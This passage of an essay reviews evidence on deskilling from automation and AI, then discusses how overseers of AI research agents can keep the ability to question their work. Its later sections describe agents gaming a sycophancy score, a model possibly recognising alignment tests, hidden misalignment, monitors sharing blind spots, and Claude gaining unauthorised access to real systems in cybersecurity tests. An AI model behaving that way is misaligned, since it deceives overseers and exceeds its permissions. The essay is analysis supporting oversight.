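The pilots navigated much less well. They had to find their way with radio beacons instead of the computer that normally tracks the route, and none of them had practised this recently. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Fifteen could still tune the equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how it worked. The serious errors came when pilots failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next, so in effect they had stopped asking themselves those questions.

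Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument faults, then introduced three such faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| Fault | Said that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging behind | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Heading indicator off | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 |

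Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but about a third did not compare the bad altimeter or heading indicator with the others in the cockpit. All five who did not check the other altimeters drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the problem.

These pilots were still good at noticing that something was odd, but they were weak at turning this into a definite question, such as "Which altimeter is wrong?", and pursuing it. This suggests that problem finding might outlast question formulation when people stop practising both. However, the pilots knew they were in an experiment, and a needle in the wrong place is easier to notice than a slightly low number of chest infections.

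Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that found the same difference between manual and mental skills. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. Their well-learned control of the plane had hardly faded, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the plane's position and recognising abnormal situations. Asking questions is presumably more like these mental skills.

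Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56), though with 16 pilots the true correlation could be anywhere from about .1 to .8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they let their minds drift. But easily distracted pilots might make more errors regardless of how they had spent the previous ten years.

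Casner and colleagues also did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had always navigated by beacon. All 16 had once trained with beacons, so loss of skill is the most likely explanation for their navigation errors, but the study did not observe the decline.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) does have measurements from before and after AI was introduced. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021, and from then on the date determined whether it was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done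 without AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

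Despite the paper's title, this looks more like lower effort than deskilling. The doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience and still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so it would be surprising if they had lost so much skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the system may become less motivated and less focused without it. Nobody tested whether a reminder would have brought the detection rate back up.

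The AI may not be the cause. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, or the doctors may have been more rushed. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found before the AI was introduced. That smaller fall could be chance, but a change in patients or workload would explain both falls.

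The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 to 0.063), so any additional growths the doctors missed were probably mostly less dangerous ones.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one hospital for three years, with AI in half of its examination units, and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved even when they worked without AI, and the others stayed about the same. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI system. The study also left out examinations by novices.

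Both results can be right, because doctors may relax when a new tool arrives and later learn from what it shows them. Together, the results give little support to the idea that experts quickly lose a skill they still use every week. A scientist who hands whole projects to agents would stop using her skill altogether, so she is more like the pilots who no longer navigated by beacon.

### Learners who have AI from the start

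The evidence is better for skills people have not yet learned, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help from AI.

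The people with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. During the tasks, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. This fits Koberda's view that people learn from failed attempts.

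Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
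| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven who asked only conceptual questions did about as well as the programmers without AI. They made many errors and fixed these themselves. But they chose this approach and may have been more curious or capable to begin with, so their results don't show that asking good questions protects people from the harm. Two people are also far too few to show that asking about finished code works best. The experiment lasted about an hour, and Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish the tasks as fast as they could, which probably encouraged them to delegate.

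Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent that edits code directly. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used the agent, and the others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users built better games but correctly answered far fewer questions about their own code. Students who knew little about web programming built games as good as those of students who knew a lot, so a teacher who saw only the games could not have told them apart. Understanding a program you have just made is different from having a lasting skill, as Balepur and colleagues stress, but it is hard to learn from a program you don't understand.

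The largest experiment took place at a high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gave some pupils ordinary access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, and gave others a version with safeguards, which offered hints without giving away the answer. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions.

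KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary version solved 48% more practice problems than pupils with no AI, and pupils with the guarded version solved 127% more. On a later test without AI, the pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the guarded version scored about the same as the pupils without AI. The safeguards therefore prevented most of the harm, but the pupils who used the guarded version did much better in practice without doing better on the test, so a teacher could easily mistake their practice scores for learning.

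AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They were then tested without AI, once straight afterwards and again a week later. Students who could use ordinary ChatGPT while studying scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on the first test and 0.27 higher on the second. Some of the gain on the first test may have come from cheating, because the students who had used ChatGPT broke the test's rules more often.

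The students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment had to learn facts and concepts, and 44% of those allowed to use AI had it explain something difficult, while only 16% had it draft text. The pupils in Turkey had to learn to solve problems, and Bastani and colleagues think many used the ordinary version as a "crutch". An explanation is more likely to teach someone what gene editing is than how to solve an equation or recognise an experiment worth doing.

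### Go players who got better

Professional Go players are the best example of experts who improved after machines overtook them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using a strong program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. Move quality rose markedly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves not found in any earlier recorded game, and these tended to be better than the new moves players had made before AlphaGo's win.

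The programs probably caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes research in which players with access to the programs improved significantly, while players in the Korean army, who had no access, did not.

The rise in new moves is weaker evidence of originality, because a move can be new to human Go when a player has copied it from a machine. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, human players have chosen the same moves as a strong program much more often since one became publicly available in 2017. If scientists learned from AI systems in the same way, their questions might seem new compared with the old literature but still come from the machine.

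Even so, Go shows that people can use a superhuman program for years and get better at a difficult thinking skill. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* explains that the programs are now standard tools for teaching and reviewing games. A player can ask what would have happened after a different move and get an immediate answer. Like the chess players in Klowden and Tao's example, she has to play tournaments without the program, so she gets regular practice and finds out whether she has learned anything.

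### What people ask when AI is at hand

All of these studies measured skill at answering questions or carrying out tasks. If asking depends on knowledge of the field, as the research on problem finding suggests, people who learn less with AI will probably ask worse questions later. That is an inference, and direct evidence on asking is much more limited.

Shen and Tamkin counted 79 requests for an explanation, 51 for code and 9 for help with an error in what the programmers typed to the assistant. Of the 25 people whose recordings they could study, 21 asked for an explanation at least once. So people with the assistant still asked about things they didn't understand. There is no comparable count for the programmers without AI, who typed their questions into a search engine or didn't ask them.

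In Balepur and colleagues' study, students building a game sent an average of 5.8 prompts if they had the agent and 11.6 if they had the limited chatbot. Everyone then had to extend their game using the limited chatbot. Those who had previously used the agent now sent 6.8 prompts and the others sent 4.7, a difference that could be chance. Because the first group did not keep sending fewer prompts once the agent was gone, the earlier gap looks like an effect of the tool rather than a change in the students. However, a prompt is not always a question, and the whole session took an afternoon at most.

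In *ChatGPT*, Anderson (2026) compared how ten advanced students worked on a change to a large program, five with AI and five without. Both groups showed all 25 kinds of problem-solving behaviour identified in the study. This shows that people can keep up these habits while using AI, but the study is too small to show that most will.

AI can also train people to ask questions. In *GPT-3-Driven Pedagogical Agents to Train Children's Curious Question-Asking Skills* (2023), Abdelghani and colleagues had 75 children aged nine and ten read short texts, with hints to help them think of questions. Some hints led to one particular question, and others left several possible questions open. Hints written by a language model worked about as well as similar ones written by people, and children with the open hints did better than the rest. The study doesn't show that the children were still asking better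 questions a year later, or that adults can learn to find scientific problems this way.

The largest change in the questions people ask publicly has been on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time.

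Fewer posted questions don't show that programmers are getting worse at asking, since they can put the same questions to a chatbot. A programmer who used to post ten questions a year and now posts two may be asking an AI system two hundred. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey that compares programming with and without AI, searching documentation and forums fell more than any other activity when people used AI. Solving hard problems independently was practically unchanged, though these results are programmers' impressions of their own work.

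If programmers had lost the skill, we would also expect the remaining questions to get worse. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in post quality, as judged by other users, and activity fell by similar amounts among experienced and inexperienced users. Six months is also very little time for programmers in general to lose the skill of asking questions.

The move to private questions could still weaken the skill in the long run. Stack Overflow users expect anyone who posts a question to say what she has tried and to cut her code down to the smallest example that shows the problem. This gives programmers practice in asking questions, and they sometimes find the answer while doing it. An AI assistant will accept a pasted error message without any of this work. But the programmer can also ask it follow-up questions that she might have been too embarrassed to post, so it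 is hard to say whether she gets less practice overall or just a different kind.

### How to find out whether scientists lose the skill

None of these studies followed scientists for years to see whether their questions got better or worse. An experiment that did would need to test how well scientists ask questions without AI help, and to distinguish lost skill from lower effort.

Suppose a funder recruited experienced scientists and new doctoral students who had not yet worked with research agents. A random half would get agents that could run whole projects. The other half could use AI for explanations and code but would have to plan and attempt the work themselves. Once a year, everyone would spend a day without AI, looking at raw data from their own field that contained a few irregularities nobody had pointed out. They would write down the questions they wanted to investigate, and specialists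 would rate the questions without knowing who had written them.

At some of these sessions, a randomly chosen half of the participants could win a large prize for the best question. If the prize raised the agent users' scores to the level of the others', they had only been trying less hard. If experienced scientists stayed below their own first scores despite the prize, they had probably lost some skill, and a few months of practice should restore much of it. Students who had never developed the skill would ask questions that hardly improved over the years, while other students' questions did improve.

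The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. For a difference of 0.3, which would be worth knowing about, that is about 175 scientists in each group. If the first year's scores correlated at .6 with later ones, adjusting for them would cut this to about 110. The study would need those numbers separately for students and for experienced scientists. It would also need several raters for every question, since the safety researchers in TASTE hardly agreed at all about which proposals were better until they had discussed them.

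The hardest part would be keeping the group without AI from using it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even on a short task. A doctoral student who saw her friends publishing three papers a year with agents would be unlikely to go without them for four years. A more practical version would give agents to laboratories at different times and compare those that already had them with those still waiting. This would show changes over a year or two but miss slower ones.

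### Conditions that preserved skill

The studies agree reasonably well that people are protected when they still have to make the attempt themselves. Pupils in Turkey whose tool gave only hints did about as well as those without AI, and so did seven of Shen and Tamkin's programmers who asked the AI only about concepts. The Turkish result is stronger because the researchers decided which pupils got the hints-only tool.

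Many programmers seem to know this. In interviews for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 19 of 20 said they build their own understanding before delegating unfamiliar work, most of them by asking the AI for explanations. These are self-reports, and one interviewee admitted to occasionally submitting AI-written code without adequate review. In the accompanying survey, 64% named the loss of skills as a problem.

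*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the effect did not vary significantly with the subject, the type of task, the length of the study or the AI system. But these categories don't separate students who ask for hints from students who copy answers, which is the difference that mattered in Turkey.

For experts, regular work without the machine seems to matter most. Go players do this in every tournament, and the doctors in both colonoscopy studies did it whenever the AI was off. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. The practice also has to be varied. Casner's pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better with the three faults than those who didn't, possibly because airline training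 repeats a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and so recommended teaching general strategies.

For asking, this would mean regularly looking for questions before seeing the machine's. The doctor could read twenty patients' records every week, write down anything that seemed odd and how she would check it, and only then open the system's list. She would practice formulating questions as well as noticing things, which the pilots' results suggest she would need. Comparing the two lists would also show her what she tends to miss, much as a Go player learns by reviewing a game. An hour a week might be enough to keep up a skill she already has, but her younger colleague, who has yet to acquire it, would probably need far more.

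## What people overseeing AI research agents must be able to ask

A doctor who stops noticing odd patterns mostly harms her own research, but an *overseer* who does the same can do wider harm. An overseer is the person responsible for assigning, checking and stopping the work of AI research agents. The agents will spend weeks on whatever question she gives them, and other people will rely on the result.

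### Five questions about one assignment

Suppose customers of an AI company complain that its assistant tells them what they want to hear, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*. An overseer gives a team of agents a sycophancy test and tells them to train the assistant until its score falls.

Before she assigns anything, she should ask what to study. Some customers may have made a factual mistake that the assistant accepted. Others may have spent weeks on a bad business plan while the assistant kept praising it. Factual mistakes are much easier to test for, so if nobody asks which complaints matter most, the agents will probably study those mistakes and neglect the praise for bad plans.

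She also has to ask how success is measured. Suppose a test uses questions the assistant can answer, has a simulated user insist on a wrong answer, and counts how often the assistant gives in. An assistant that never changed its answer would score very well. The table uses invented figures and adds a column that the test leaves out.

| Assistant | Gives in when the user is wrong (tested) | Accepts a correction when the user is right (not tested) |
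|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 70% |
| Trained to be stubborn | 5% | 10% |
| Trained as the overseer intended | 5% | 70% |

The stubborn assistant gets the same score as the one she wanted. The test may have been sensible at first, when assistants that gave in less often usually had better judgement. But agents that try hundreds of ways to lower the score may well find one that doesn't improve the assistant's judgement, so she has to keep asking whether the score still tracks sycophancy. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three such projects at the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that the scores agents tried to improve often failed to capture the intent of the task.

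When a good score comes back, the overseer should ask what else could explain it. One possibility is luck. If agents try 150 equally good methods and the scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the methods' true score. With a standard deviation of 3 points, chance alone adds about 8 points. Another possibility is that the assistant has learned to recognise a test. METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 raised this possibility about the model's good results on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If the overseer doesn't ask, the company may release an assistant that stands up to users only when it is being tested.

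She then needs to ask what nobody tested. The agents may have tried only short conversations in English, or never checked whether the assistant got worse at something else. Even a completely accurate report on the tests they ran can give her no reason to think of the tests they didn't run.

Finally, she has to ask whether the work should stop. An automatic rule can halt the agents when the score stops improving, but it can't detect that the score has become meaningless or that customers now have a worse problem. If she doesn't ask, the agents will keep producing small improvements and her staff will keep reading about them. At Arcadia Impact, a single run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, described in dense jargon.

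### A study in which people had supplied the measures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents assignments very like this one in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and letting a person's demographic group shape the answer. Each agent proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about half an hour and received a score, then repeated the process for up to two days. The agents reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

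For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of work on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, and the researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it did, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

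The study is good evidence that agents can find ways to improve a given score. It does not test problem formulation, because people had already turned each failure into something a program could measure. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures, defined the behaviour to fix in each, and picked three to five sets of test questions for the agents to work on. They read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each set to check that it measured the intended behaviour. Then they chose small models with plenty of room to improve. All ten results would be F-0 on Tian and Narayanan's scale.

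Even the way of combining scores was a human decision about what success meant. For each set of questions, Chen and colleagues calculated

fraction of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

and then took the geometric mean of the fractions. Suppose a method closes 64% of the gap on two tests of sycophancy and 1% on a third. The ordinary average is 43%, but the geometric mean is only 16%, so the agents have good reason to improve the third. Somebody had to foresee that agents might otherwise neglect a difficult test.

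The agents did about as well in thirty runs that started from their own ideas as in thirty that started from a researcher's, so they did not need help choosing an approach. But nobody asked them to choose a failure or invent a way to measure it, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare to have a test.

In METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026), the model had to choose for itself which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise in an open-ended research task, and it chose poorly. It did well on many of METR's hardest software tasks, so it evidently did not lack technical skill. This evidence covers only one task and one model, now half a year old.

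One result from the August study shows why an overseer would still need to ask questions. In an extra run on sycophancy, the agents could use only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel. The resulting method did at least as well on the score the agents were trying to improve, but worse in an open-ended audit, in which another model invented new situations and looked for sycophantic behaviour. This was a single run, and the audit could be the faulty measure, but someone who saw only the score would not have known there was anything to investigate.

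The other detail is that the tests could miss sizeable losses in the model's general abilities. Every method had to pass a check for such damage. All ten passed, but scores for following instructions fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check used only 200 prompts, so it could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these falls could be chance. But if training had no effect and each result were a coin toss, all ten scores would fall only once in 1,024 times. Several cases shared a model and its starting score, so a more cautious calculation counts each of the five models once, which gives one in 32. Chen and colleagues report the falls and say that the check only rules out a collapse. An overseer who saw only that all ten methods had passed would have to think of looking at the scores together.

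### Good work on the wrong problem

An overseer may still be able to judge answers after she has lost the ability to notice that a question is missing. The airline pilots in the previous section could still fly and notice faulty instruments, but many failed to turn what they noticed into a question and pursue it. An overseer in the same position would find mistakes in an agent's code or statistics and send the work back. But she would approve the stubborn assistant, because everything in the report about it was correct.

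This weakness matters more as agents improve. Suppose that of 100 projects, 20 are badly done and another 10 are well done but address the wrong problem. An overseer who catches 19 of the 20 badly done projects and none of the other 10 will approve 11 that she should have rejected. If the agents improve until only two projects are badly done, her record of catching bad work will look excellent, but she will still approve at least 10 projects that she should have rejected, and nearly all her errors will be ones she can't see.

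Her approval also affects later work. Once the company believes it has fixed sycophancy, it will probably stop looking for it, and other teams may use the same test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could also lead people to believe that a badly misaligned AI system is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. The argument does not depend on anyone losing a skill, because some of these errors are hard for anybody to see.

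No study has followed overseers to see whether they lose the ability to notice missing questions. A rapid loss seems unlikely for experienced people who still do some research. The more immediate risk is that companies promote people who never had the ability, perhaps because they were very good at running agents. The disagreements among the safety researchers in TASTE suggest that there may be less of this ability to lose than people assume.

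### Whether oversight takes less expertise than research

Checking work is often easier than doing it. A building inspector can find a dangerous staircase without being able to design a house, partly because the inspector works from a building code, which records questions engineers learned to ask after earlier accidents. An overseer of AI research agents who had a similar set of questions might need only moderate expertise.

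Some of the five questions could go into such a code. "How many methods did the agents try before reporting this one?" and "Does the assistant still accept corrections?" take little skill to ask once somebody has written them down. Thinking of such a question for the first time is the hard part. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example from aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Engineers were checking only that the automation met that specification. Human-factors researchers from outside their field asked whether pilots understood what the automation was doing, and introduced the idea of *mode confusion*, in which a crew is mistaken about what the automatic system is set to do. An airline can now train every pilot to watch for it.

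AI safety has few settled questions of this kind, so an overseer cannot yet rely on a list that others have written. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether a more powerful AI system would try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether a company's training has improved a model's behaviour or only taught it to do well on the company's tests.

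Even reading the agents' work takes expertise. Researchers at Arcadia Impact often formed wrong impressions when they read the records of their agents' runs. They were specialists who had set up the projects themselves, so a less expert overseer would presumably do worse. Oversight may need less expertise than research when the problem is familiar and the measure of success is well understood, but not when the assignment is new.

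### Questions supplied by AI

An overseer who can't think of a question could ask an AI system for one. A current model could probably list most of the questions about the sycophancy test within a minute, including whether the assistant had merely become stubborn. Recognising a good question is easier than inventing one, so this should help people who have lost some of their skill, as well as skilled people who forget things.

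Chen and colleagues make the more ambitious proposal of training a model to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation of AI systems. The developer would train it on earlier generations, giving it what people knew about one generation and scoring its predictions against the failures they later found in the next. This resembles a historical backtest, and it would help people decide what to study. However, a few generations of models provide very little data, and the dangerous failures may be those with no precedent.

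Companies also have a commercial reason to make models good at asking conceptual questions, because good research agents need this skill. In a discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one participant points out that ordinary science depends on questions such as "is this measuring what I think it's measuring". Rewarding correct results may not be enough to teach models to ask them.

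The main limitation is that the overseer still has to choose which explanations to investigate. A list of fifty is little use if she has time for only three, and the models in TASTE were poor at ranking safety proposals. She may also mistake a long list for a complete one. A model given only the agents' report can suggest that customers might have other complaints, but it has no access to what customers have been telling the support staff.

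For now, the sensible use of AI is to make sure nobody forgets a standard question. An overseer should still write her own list first, as the doctor does before opening the system's list of patterns.

### What outside evaluators could and could not find out

A company could also rely on outsiders to ask what its own staff overlook. For example, METR examined whether Anthropic's evidence supported the conclusion in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

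The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This matters because a reason based on limited capabilities gets weaker as new models become more capable. If the reviewers had asked only whether the risk was low, they would have agreed with Anthropic and missed how much that judgment depended on the models' limits.

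They also asked whether Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one, and were not confident that they would. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that if it is low, the company's methods will correctly indicate this 95% of the time.

| If the risk is high, the methods still say "low" | Chance that the risk is high, after the methods say "low" |
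|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 1.2% |
| 70% of the time | 7.6% |

A result of "low" is of little use if the methods usually produce it either way. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they could not determine whether the models had hidden misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

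METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic had based that conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

Better access does not remove the difficulty. In the autumn, METR received extensive private data from Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't examine it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from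 the July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Preparing to show work to outsiders can reveal gaps in it before they ask anything. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the AI agents doing the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August while preparing to show METR the whole collection, and it led them to a fourth incident.

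Outside evaluators can therefore replace part of an individual overseer's skill. They are most useful for large, infrequent decisions, such as whether a company's argument about risk is sound. An overseer who assigns work to agents every morning can't wait until October for a review of models from July. Evaluators also have to learn how to ask questions, and many presumably learned by doing the kind of research that agents are now taking over.

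### Similar models and shared blind spots

Adding more questioners helps much less if they all overlook the same things. Suppose each reviewer misses one flaw in five. The table shows how often all the reviewers miss the same flaw, first if their mistakes are independent, and then if one flaw in ten is of a kind that they all miss.

| Reviewers | All miss it (independent mistakes) | All miss it (shared blind spot) |
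|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |

If five reviewers share a blind spot, the third, fourth and fifth add almost nothing. Someone who wrongly assumed the five were independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 300. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument about automated safety research. Agents share training data and often the same underlying model, their results rest on the same assumptions and methods, and human researchers also share biases. An overall assessment can be wrong even if every piece of evidence in it is correct.

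Companies already use related models as both agent and questioner. In the August study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the open-ended audits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from Claude models. Such a review can find reasoning errors at very little cost. But if Claude's training left it unable to see a certain kind of danger, the agent and its questioner could both miss that danger.

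A model from another company might help, though perhaps not much, given the similarities Jiang and colleagues found. A person would bring different experience, at least if she formed her own view before reading the model's. Someone from another profession might be better still, as the aviation example suggests.

An overseer could measure how often reviewers miss the same problems. She could give them fifty old projects that turned out to have asked the wrong question, none of which the models had read about in training, and record which problems each reviewer found. If two models each missed ten problems and their mistakes were independent, about two of the missed problems would be the same. If eight were the same, the second model would add little as a check on the first.

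### Keeping overseers capable

An overseer can keep her skill by regularly doing some of the work without AI. Once a month, she might read a hundred of the assistant's conversations and write down what seems wrong before seeing the agents' analysis. The indirect evidence for this is fairly good. In studies, Go players and doctors who kept working without AI maintained or improved their skills, though none of the studies tested the ability to notice that a question is missing. Practice has to be varied, so the conversations should come from different parts of the business, including parts where nobody has complained.

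Exercises with planted errors have been more disappointing. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for a medical journal three research papers, each with nine major errors added. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, by which time some of them had received training. The training had only a small effect. So planted errors are a good way to discover what reviewers miss, but a short course is unlikely to make reviewers much better at spotting errors.

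Planted errors may do more for attention than for skill. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An overseer whose agents are nearly always right is in the second situation, and planting problems regularly would make them less rare. Some of the planted problems should be good work on a bad question, such as a flawless report on the stubborn assistant. If she practices only on faulty statistics, she will improve only at finding errors she could already find.

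Apprenticeship would let newcomers see which questions an experienced overseer asks and which she drops. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman reported in *Scientific Elite* (1977) that more than half of the 92 American Nobel laureates she studied had worked under an older laureate. Many said they had mainly gained a sense of which problems mattered, rather than facts or techniques. This suggests that apprenticeship can teach people to choose questions, but laureates can also pick the most promising students, who in turn look for laureates. I know of no experiment that has separated the effect of teaching from that of selection. Companies would need to start apprenticeships while they still have overseers who did the research themselves.

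The strongest evidence is for recording questions before seeing results, though it concerns honesty more than skill. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, 2 did. The quality of ordinary care and other things also changed over this period, but some earlier researchers probably chose their question after seeing which one gave a good result.

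Chen and colleagues applied the same principle to agents. Each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before training, and could not change it after the results came in. An overseer could do the same for her own questions. Before the sycophancy project began, she would write down which complaints she wanted to fix, why she thought the test measured them, and what result would make her stop. Recording a bad question would not improve it, but after a few years she would have a dated file of her questions and could see which ones she had repeatedly failed to ask.
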